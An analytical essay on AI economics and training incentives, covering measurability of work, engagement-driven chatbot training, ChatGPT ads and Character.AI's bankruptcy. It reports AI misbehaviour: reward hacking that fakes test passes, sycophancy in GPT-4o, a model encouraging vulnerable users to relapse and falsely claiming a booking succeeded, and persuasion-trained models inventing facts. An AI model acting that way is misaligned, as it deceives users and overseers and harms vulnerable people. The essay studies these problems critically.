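| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A short script that renames a thousand files belongs in the safe industrial zone, because anyone can check the files afterwards. An agent's rewrite of a bank's payment system may belong in the runaway risk zone, because the new system could run perfectly for eight months and then fail on the last day of a leap year.

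Catalini and colleagues also predict a shift from what economists call skill-biased technical change, in which computers raise the pay of educated workers relative to others, to "measurability-biased technical change". They expect pay for any measurable task to fall towards the cost of the computing power that does it, however difficult or prestigious the task used to be. The gains would go to people whose work nobody can measure and to those willing to take responsibility for what machines produce.

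Measurable work attracts AI first, but if many companies can train on the same kind of tests, competition should lower prices and pass the benefit to customers. Catalini and colleagues therefore advise investors to fund what is not yet measurable. There are signs of such competition. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But that is under 4% of its third-quarter revenue, and the company still had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, so the price of coding is still some way above the cost of computing.

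The theory assumes that AI work keeps getting cheaper, which the 40% fall in Anthropic's cost per task supports. It also assumes that firms gain by releasing work they haven't checked because other people bear much of the harm. That will often be true of software sold to the public, but less often of a company's own payroll system. A third assumption is that people learn to check work mainly by doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs eventually leaves too few experts. Catalini and colleagues partly counter this themselves, since they expect AI-generated practice to help people reach mastery faster.

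The weakest assumption, to my mind at least as far as code is concerned, is that checking must stay expensive.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. For example, two independent checkers that each miss 10% of faults will together miss only 1%. But if the second misses 80% of the faults the first missed, together they miss 8%, which is little better than using one checker.

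Unlike a second opinion of this kind, a test suite runs the program and compares the result with the right answer, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots unless a similar model wrote the tests. Software that checks mathematical proofs is similar. For anything that people can specify precisely, the cost of checking can fall along with the cost of making, so the gap between them need not widen. People still have to decide what to specify, and a test for double taxation won't detect that the repair has deleted customers' addresses.

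Recent sales also fit poorly with the theory's account of the past. Catalini and colleagues say that the first successful AI products were in areas where a person can check the output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. But much of the recent growth comes from a product that plans, writes, tests and debugs code across large systems, and no one can check that work in seconds. Either automated tests are doing much of the checking that the theory assigns to people, which would count against the theory, or companies are accepting a lot of code they haven't properly checked, which the theory predicts.

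### Passing the test without doing the job

One of the two repairs that passed might correct the tax calculation, while the other might look for a $100 order and print $120. Both have a reward of 1 and an A of +1.73, so training makes both kinds of repair more likely. AI researchers call the second kind reward hacking, which means getting the reward without doing the task.

The problem gets worse as tasks get harder. If a model finds an honest solution 60% of the time and a shortcut 3% of the time, about one in twenty of the successes that training reinforces is a shortcut. If it finds an honest solution only 1% of the time and the shortcut rate stays at 3%, three in four are shortcuts. Developers need hard tasks to keep improving a model, so they will keep creating the conditions in which training reinforces cheating most.

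A better check can reverse this. If the tests include a $250 order, the shortcut fails and only one of the eight attempts has a reward of 1. That attempt's A rises to +2.65, while the shortcut's drops from +1.73 to −0.38, so training now discourages the shortcut.

Many of the problems that tests miss are more ordinary than cheating. METR reported in March 2026 that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming tasks. Their objections included poor code quality and changes that broke other code. The changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would. The result is therefore a poor guide to what current agents can do, but it is better evidence that code can pass these tests and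 still not be good enough for an experienced reviewer to accept.

This resembles the case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who gets a bonus for speed and neglects the details. Code that is hard to read can still pass its tests. It causes problems for the buyer later, when someone has to change it, and by then the developer has finished training the model.

Cheating could also spread after training, when several agents work together. An agent bases its next step partly on the files and messages it has read, so an agent that sees another's shortcut accepted may become more likely to use it too.

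If so, testing an agent by itself could understate the risk. A firm might find that an agent cheats on 2% of its tasks, decide that its reviewers can handle that rate, and then run 50 copies on a shared project where each can see which of the others' cheats succeeded. Since rejecting cheats did little to stop the copying, the firm may also need to hide failed cheats from the other agents.

### Rewards for work that has no tests

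Developers can extend this kind of training to work that no program can check outright. One way is to have a second model grade each answer against a rubric, a list of specific requirements. For a letter advising a tenant, the rubric might give three points for naming the right law, two for stating the deadline to respond, and one for telling the tenant to keep copies. Each item is easier to judge than the quality of the whole letter. Experts can write the rubrics, and human reviewers can regrade a sample to find the second model's mistakes.

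Such a grader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it judges 90% of answers correctly, and only 10 of every 100 answers are good. It will then approve 9 good answers and 9 bad ones, so half of the rewards go to bad answers. If its mistakes are random, training still moves in the right direction, only more slowly, because a good answer is nine times as likely as a bad one to be rewarded. But if it makes the same mistake every time, such as approving any letter that cites a law confidently, the model can learn to exploit it. Human reviewers are most useful for finding these consistent mistakes, and a fairly small sample may be enough to reveal them.

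Some work outside programming also has a built-in check on whether it succeeded. Meta reported that Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, used an AI agent on WhatsApp to take customers from choosing a vehicle to paying for it. The agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help, and daily bookings through WhatsApp were 44% higher than in the same period a year earlier. A completed booking is almost as easy to record as a passed test. But as with other recorded conversions, some of those customers would have booked anyway, by telephone or on the website. An agent trained to maximise bookings might also learn to persuade people to rent a larger car.

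Zuckerberg expects to charge businesses for more of these products only when they achieve results, as Meta's ad system does. The event that triggers the payment could then also serve as the reward in training. This would work well for bookings and sales, but it would be much harder to apply to a legal opinion, whose quality may become clear only if someone sues.

For general office work, the evidence from 2026 is mostly commercial and mixed. In January, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that reads files and operates other software for office staff. Rijo quotes the company as saying that adoption "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same stage. Yet in the third quarter, business users who didn't use Claude Code still cost their employers less than $75 a month. This low spending suggests that employers have not yet handed over long stretches of office work as they have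 with coding. It doesn't prove that the tools work badly, because drafting a letter takes far less computing power than testing a large program.

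## Chatbots trained on approval and retention

Ordinary conversation has no automatic tests like those for code, but users' behavior provides evidence about a chatbot's replies. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, ask for a different answer, continue or end the conversation, and sometimes return the next day. A developer could turn any of these signals into a reward for training. If developers do, the third link in the complaint, that they train AI systems to raise engagement, is true of language models as well as feeds.

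### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

At least one company has done this openly. Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe how it used its customers' behaviour to choose the chatbots' replies:

1. Software labels the replies in millions of past conversations. In one version, a reply gets a 1 if the user went on to send at least two more messages, and a 0 if not.
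2. A small language model learns to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. This is the reward model.
3. When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts four replies, and the app shows the one that the reward model scores highest.

Suppose a user writes that it is late and they should sleep. The reply "Good night" might have a 20% chance of getting two more messages from them, and a reply that hints at a secret might have a 70% chance. The app would show the second reply, even though nobody at Chai has decided to keep people awake.

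Small improvements in each reply make conversations much longer. If a user has the same chance of continuing after every reply, raising that chance from 95% to 97% lengthens the average conversation from 20 messages to 33.

Irvine and colleagues report that conversations grew up to 70% longer and that the share of new users still active after 30 days rose by more than 30%. The retention figure comes from a test that compared three reward models with no reward model, and conversations in that test grew by much less than 70%.

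| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

(These are relative changes. A 30% rise would take retention from, say, 10% of users to 13%.)

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Asking for a different reply is close to a complaint, so much of the gain in retention probably came from removing bad replies. There must have been many of these, since the chatbot used a small model that is primitive by current standards. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether users were better off, so the experiment can't show whether Chai served its customers or hooked them. It does show that a company can build a reward from engagement without paying anyone to rate replies.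 More data helped more than a bigger reward model, which gives companies that already have many users an advantage.

### The update that users liked in the test

The best-documented case at a large laboratory concerns approval rather than time spent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

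OpenAI's second, longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the company's written guidelines and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

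An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and has an 80% chance. If approval makes up 25% of the reward and quality the rest, the frank reply earns more, 0.725 to 0.65. If approval makes up 50%, the flattering reply earns more, 0.70 to 0.65. Two changes that each add 25% would look harmless when tested separately but together produce a model that favors flattery. OpenAI says that each of its changes had also looked beneficial on its own.

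Before the launch, OpenAI's usual automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Such tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and "usage patterns". The result was weak evidence that the model was good, because OpenAI had just trained it to earn thumbs-up ratings, and a test that counts the same ratings is unlikely to reveal that they are a poor guide.

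Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

### Return visits

OpenAI did not explain what it meant by usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. Engineers had made many versions of the update and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them down to a handful. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back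 to it daily. OpenAI released HH despite objections from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone that it did too much to keep conversations going and flatter users.

On this account, OpenAI chose the model partly on the basis of return visits, whether or not they were part of the reward. Choosing between versions has a weaker influence than training. If five versions differ at random in how often people come back, the one with the highest return rate will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, while training can make many thousands of small adjustments in the same direction. But, as with Meta's feeds, the effect adds up if a company chooses this way at every update, and by then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

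The withdrawal counts against the idea that OpenAI simply maximises engagement, since it gave up a version with better figures. The complaints came from its most vocal users, who may not resemble the average user in the A/B test, so the test may have accurately measured what most people liked. The withdrawal was also only partial, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the updates that had become too sycophantic. It kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than the one before it.

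In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more. Some users found it cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

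That argument is reasonable for a tool that people use to fix a spreadsheet, but weaker for companionship. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Either way, a company that measured satisfaction by return visits would have counted the people doing worst as its most satisfied customers.

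OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from users who found its successor colder. The commercial risk was small. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o every day, perhaps 100,000 people.

### Why asking the user may not help

Surveys can partly correct what a feed recommends, because people will admit they regret some of what they watched. Surveys are less able to correct flattering advice, which people seem to rate highly even after thinking about it.

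*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The Decoder quotes a question from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human answer was that the lack of bins meant visitors were expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

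An earlier version of the study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), included a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was, but on average the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. The comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the researchers picked only posts that the forum had condemned, and individual readers would also have disagreed with some of those verdicts. Even so, 51% is a high rate of disagreement with the forum.

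In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

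These are intentions stated straight after a chat, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check who later apologised or came back. They had also asked people to recall fairly ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may well have been justified in feeling more in the right. The preference for the flattering version matters more for training. Participants expressed it in considered ratings of quality, so a developer who replaced engagement with such ratings would still be rewarding flattery.

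As a remedy, OpenAI proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the review *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make the general case for this. They argue that current training relies on ratings made at the moment of use, which reflect comfort and convenience but miss harms that develop slowly, such as lost skills or less patience with other people. They present no new data and acknowledge that training is only one cause of these problems.

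Surveying users later would catch some mistakes. If a chatbot encourages someone to send an angry email to their manager, they will probably know within a week whether that was good advice. But if it talks someone out of apologising to their sister, they may never learn how she would have responded, and could go on rating the advice highly for years.

### Two users in a hundred

A chatbot trained on user approval can learn to be sycophantic towards only some users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user confides a temptation, such as returning to drugs. Most simulated users approved of responsible advice, but 2% approved of encouragement to give in. The trained model learned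 to recognise the 2% from details in their background and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else responsible advice.

Arithmetic alone can explain this, without assuming malice in the model. Suppose the 98% approve of responsible advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the 2% approve of responsible advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 95% of the time.

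| How the model behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Responsible with everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful with everyone | 11.7% |
| Harmful only with the 2% | 80.3% |

Training that raises average approval will favour the third row if the model can tell the two groups apart. By the sample-size rule from the first section, an A/B test with about 16,000 ratings per group would detect the extra 1.3 points, which would count as an improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations, however, would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

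Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, as the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as it had before training. Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, but this barely reduced the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting, a chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and it learned to say the booking had gone through. With the filter, it stopped lying and learned to talk the customer out of the trip instead.

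The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote backgrounds for the vulnerable users that implied they were gullible, which made those users easier to spot, although the result also held without that hint. Nobody knows what share of real users would reward harmful encouragement, or whether a large company's other training would stop a model from learning to give it.

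But even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate is 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the signs. Chatbots also learn more about each user as companies add memory to their products, but paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

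### Competing for an audience

The trouble extends beyond chatbots that try to please their users. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences when selling products, campaigning for election and posting news on social media.

For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who each commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to be more likely to write messages like the one the majority picked. The table gives results for a second version of the method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. An untrained model competing with itself would win 50% of contests. GPT-4o judged which messages were misleading or false.

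| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading or false messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product information listed no material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Specific claims may well sound more convincing than vague ones, so training would reward a model for making them up.

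The effect looks smaller in the table than in El and Zou's headline figures. They report that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This is the last row of the table, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but that rise is about three extra pitches in 1,024, and the two percentages come from different versions of the training. The election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes and a 22.3% rise in disinformation, come from different models. The social media result for Qwen is large enough to take seriously, but the sales result alone would not be.

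El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic details such as age and income instead of by biographies. The models again became more persuasive. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign language again increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Which harms increase therefore seems to depend on the audience the model is trained to please.

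Real people also chose between product descriptions from the trained and untrained Llama, and they preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This is good evidence that persuasiveness learned on simulated customers carries over to real ones. But these people didn't buy anything. A real customer who expected a silicone case and received something else might return it and leave a bad review, so a seller who trained the model on sales minus returns would penalise at least some of the lies. Voters and readers can't return anything, so training is less likely to penalise falsehoods in those settings.

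### Training against flattery

Laboratories can also reward a model for disagreeing when it should. After the 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over such problems even when the A/B tests looked good. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Another approach is to train on written principles, as Anthropic does with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or foster engagement or reliance that isn't in their genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, for example, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support may be better off with other support as well. The principle states an aim that engagement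 data can't express, but Anthropic still has to judge which replies satisfy it. A human or machine judge that favors flattery could bring the problem back.

There is some evidence that such efforts work. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era is ending"), a Hungarian news report from October 2026, relays OpenAI's own figures. The share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 in targeted tests, and by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers in early measurements of real use. If these figures are right, OpenAI more than halved the share of sycophantic replies in one generation of models while competing hard for users.

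The figures can't be compared with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit disputes, because the two tests use different questions. The Decoder notes that even the least sycophantic model in that study affirmed users far more often than people did. Both tests covered models from 2025 or earlier, so neither is good evidence about the newest ones.

Companies also have commercial reasons to limit flattery. Programmers soon notice when a coding agent praises a broken program, and businesses that pay for such agents supply much of the industry's revenue. The incentive is weaker when nobody checks the answer and the user enjoys agreement. By late November 2025, OpenAI was letting ChatGPT users choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". This respects their preferences, but a flattering chatbot may be worst for the people who most want one.

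### What outsiders can't see

OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward and considered usage patterns in its launch tests. In its two explanations, it doesn't say whether return visits or conversation length have ever been part of the reward. Meta also leaves this question open in its statements about Muse Spark.

A laboratory is unlikely to train directly on return visits, because they don't show which replies brought the user back. If someone gets 20 replies on Monday and comes back on Tuesday, the visit provides a single signal for all 20, and it may have had nothing to do with any of them. Chai mostly avoided this problem by predicting what the user would do immediately after each reply. A larger company could do the same, or train a model to predict return visits and use its predictions as a reward, much as Meta does with survey answers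 about Reels. Retention could therefore still be a goal of training even if return visits aren't used directly as the reward.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that secrecy about this is itself a problem. Users of an assistant depend on developer decisions they can't inspect, such as what data to train it on, and are encouraged to trust that it is acting for them. In Lange's view, the developer therefore owes them loyalty, as a trustee does. A developer that lets retention figures shape the assistant has a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed, like a financial adviser who earns a commission on the funds they recommend. Courts have not generally treated developers this way, and critics of the broader idea dispute that digital companies can owe such duties. The idea is attractive in practice because a regulator could require a company to disclose or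 remove the conflict without first proving that a chatbot had hurt someone.

A company could settle most of the factual question of what its chatbot is trained to do by publishing the signals in its reward, their approximate weights and the figures it consults before a launch. Without that, researchers can test only how a model behaves. They could, for instance, tell each new version in a thousand separate conversations that they are about to log off, and count how often it tries to keep them talking. If the count rose between versions, users would have reason to be wary, but the researchers still couldn't tell whether the developer had rewarded long conversations or only replies that people liked.

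## Paying for chatbots: ads, subscriptions and the failure of Character.AI

How much a company wants longer conversations depends partly on who pays for them. Every reply uses computing power, which costs money, and a company that sells ads earns that money back differently from one that sells subscriptions.

Suppose a reply costs *c* to compute and ads bring in an average of *a* per message. Each extra message then earns the company *a* − *c*. If a free app shows an ad every ten messages and gets 1 cent per ad, *a* is 0.1 cents. With a small model that costs 0.04 cents per reply, the company gains 0.06 cents from each extra message and wants as many as it can get. With a larger model that costs 0.3 cents per reply, it loses 0.2 cents on each extra message, so it loses the most money on its heaviest users.

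Under a flat subscription, an extra message costs c and brings in nothing at the time. The ideal customer would seem to be one who pays and never logs in, but such people tend to cancel. If the message raises the chance of renewal by Δ, and a renewal is worth V, the company's gain is

Δ × V − c

If a typical subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages that cost 1 cent each, the company keeps $14 a month. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, someone who renews will pay for another ten months on average, so V is $140. A hundred extra messages cost $1, so the company gains if they raise the chance of renewal by more than 0.7 percentage points.

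A new subscriber who has barely tried the product could easily respond that strongly, so the company has good reason to encourage that person to use it more. Someone who sends 3,000 messages a month costs $30 and pays $20, so the company would be better off if they wrote less. A company that sells subscriptions therefore needs enough engagement to make people renew, while one funded by ads benefits from more engagement without limit, as long as a is larger than c.

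Most of the cost of running a feed of AI-generated video, such as OpenAI's Sora app or Meta's Vibes (both released in late 2025), comes from generating the clips. On Reels, the people who film the videos bear that cost. Suppose an AI-generated clip costs 20 cents to make and each view brings in 0.1 cents from ads. If users watch 50 clips for every one they make, the company gets back 5 cents for every 20 it spends. Its losses would shrink if users watched more clips and grow if they made more, although both activities count as engagement.

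### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The test would include only logged-in American adults on the free version or on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. A labelled ad would appear below an answer when a product was relevant to the conversation.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. The lower limit makes sense if a message without ads costs OpenAI money and earns it nothing.

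ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly, reaching annualized revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at more than 100,000 in October, up from 20,000 in late August. In early December, finance chief Sarah Friar said annualized revenue had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the rate may well fall.

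These sums are still small for a product with over a billion weekly users. Even $3 billion a year is about $3 per user, counting those who never see an ad, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. At $2 billion a year, ads would supply about 5% of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

Ad income also varies widely between conversations. Someone looking for a cottage in Santa Fe might click an ad after two messages, while someone who talks about their depression for three hours should bring in nothing, because OpenAI said it would keep ads away from health, mental health and politics during the test. If most of the income comes from conversations about things people might buy, OpenAI gains little from longer conversations in general and more from people bringing their shopping questions to ChatGPT first. More worryingly, it could also gain by steering other conversations towards things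 that are for sale.

### Have OpenAI's promises held?

In its January principles, OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would not see people's conversations. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The February and August posts repeat the first two promises and leave out the one about time. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since both posts refer back to OpenAI's ad principles. But the promise about time was narrower than it may sound, because it doesn't mention return visits. A company can avoid prolonging visits and still work hard to bring people back every day. OpenAI had set a target for daily users only three months before.

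The evidence that answers have stayed independent comes from OpenAI itself. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and that few people dismissed the ads. These results suggest that users still trust ChatGPT, but they wouldn't show whether its answers slightly favoured advertisers. Someone who asks for a good tent and gets a plausible recommendation can't tell whether the answer would have been different without the ads.

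Outside researchers could ask the same thousand shopping questions from free accounts with ads on and with ads off, and count how often the answers name an advertiser's products. A difference would be strong evidence that ads affect the answers. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because both sets of accounts would show the same bias if OpenAI had trained their shared model in a way that favoured advertisers. To check for that, the researchers would also need to compare new models with ones from before February.

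The way advertisers pay gives some reason to keep checking OpenAI's promise about answers. By August, advertisers in most campaigns paid per click or bid for an outcome such as a sale. Advertisers were also using OpenAI's "pixel", code that reports what visitors do on an advertiser's website. OpenAI's ad system can therefore optimize for recorded conversions, as Meta's does. This doesn't break the promise if separate systems choose the ads and write the replies, but slightly different replies could now raise OpenAI's ad revenue. For example, a reply that compares three new tents is a better place for a tent ad than one that says the old tent only needs new seam tape.

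It is also unclear whether the ads are profitable for the companies that buy them. OpenAI cites an online shop whose ads were credited with sales worth three times their cost over 28 days. If the shop keeps half of each sale as gross profit, it made $1.50 on those sales for every $1 of advertising, so it broke even only if at least two thirds of them would not have happened without the ads. People who ask a chatbot which tent to buy may already be close to buying one, like the people who searched for eBay by name. However, a technology partner reported that over 80% of the traffic from its ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

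MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced its milestone, agencies were saying on LinkedIn that the ads weren't performing for them. The number of advertisers has since multiplied. Perhaps the results improved, or perhaps advertisers will try a new channel before they can measure the returns, as employers did with AI office assistants.

### Two other answers: no ads, and ads somewhere else

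Anthropic has decided against putting ads in Claude. The decision removes one reason to prolong conversations and costs Anthropic very little. Claude's audience is about a seventh the size of ChatGPT's, according to the American forecast mentioned earlier. Even at OpenAI's post-Cyber Monday rate, showing ads to that audience would bring in roughly $440 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. A company that depended on consumers instead of programmers would find the same decision much harder. Anthropic also sells individual subscriptions, so it still has an interest in getting people to use Claude often enough to renew.

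Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise their ads, so a conversation can earn money without containing an ad. Suppose someone asks Meta AI about hiking boots, and this makes each of the next 50 ads they see worth 0.2 cents more. The question then earns Meta 10 cents, probably far more than the reply cost. Another twenty messages about the same boots would add almost nothing. Meta therefore gains more from a user who mentions many plans briefly than from one who discusses a single plan at length.

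### Two hours a day, 44 cents a month

Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, is close to an ideal test of whether engagement pays. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the company had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app (Rijo, 2026: *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*). The company was valued at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, 2026: *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

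The table takes income and losses from Rijo and costs from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays Koebler's reporting on the same declaration. The costs are monthly averages for January to August 2026, and the other figures are for August.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Subscription income | $2.8 million |
| Advertising income | $2.5 million |
| Computing | $7.0 million |
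| Salaries and benefits | $2.5 million |
| Operating loss | $8–9 million |

The company earned about 44 cents per user per month. If the two-hour average applies to every day, that is less than a cent for each hour people spent with its characters.

A large part of the problem was that Character.AI earned little from its users. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* gives the subscription price as $9.99 a month. At that price, $2.8 million in monthly subscription revenue implies about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. Ads brought in about 21 cents a month per free user, while computing cost about 58 cents per user. Unless free users write much less than subscribers do, ad revenue from them was well below the cost of serving them, and each additional hour they spent increased the loss.

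Advertisers probably paid so little because a conversation with a fictional character, such as a vampire, doesn't reveal much about what someone wants to buy, and a brand may not want to appear next to whatever the character says. Character.AI had also started selling ads only in mid-2025 and relied on outside advertising networks, which usually take a share of the money.

Computing was the largest cost listed, although the company had cut it from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025. It saved money by renting cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download, instead of developing its own. Koebler argues that these cuts made the product worse and still didn't save the company.

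A feed has an advantage here because the platform only has to choose among posts that other people supply, while a chatbot must compute every reply. But Chai, the rival app that trained its chatbots on engagement, seems to have done better than Character.AI. In a press release, Chai AI (2026) put its annual recurring revenue at $100 million, while Character.AI's August income works out at about $64 million a year. *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*, from the investment research site Sacra, attributes Chai's lower computing costs partly to its smaller models. These figures are for revenue, not profit, so Chai may be losing money too. Still, the comparison makes Koebler's headline look too general, and Anthropic's operating margin of 15% makes it look more so.

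### Would it have survived without the lawsuits?

CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that several families sued the company, claiming their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the app. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint alleging that the app encouraged suicide and exposed minors to sexual content. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed its bankruptcy on "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

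Legal bills alone can't explain Character.AI's failure, because the company would have lost about $4.2 million a month without them. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month, against income of $5.3 million. According to Koebler, the bankruptcy filings also describe the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems.

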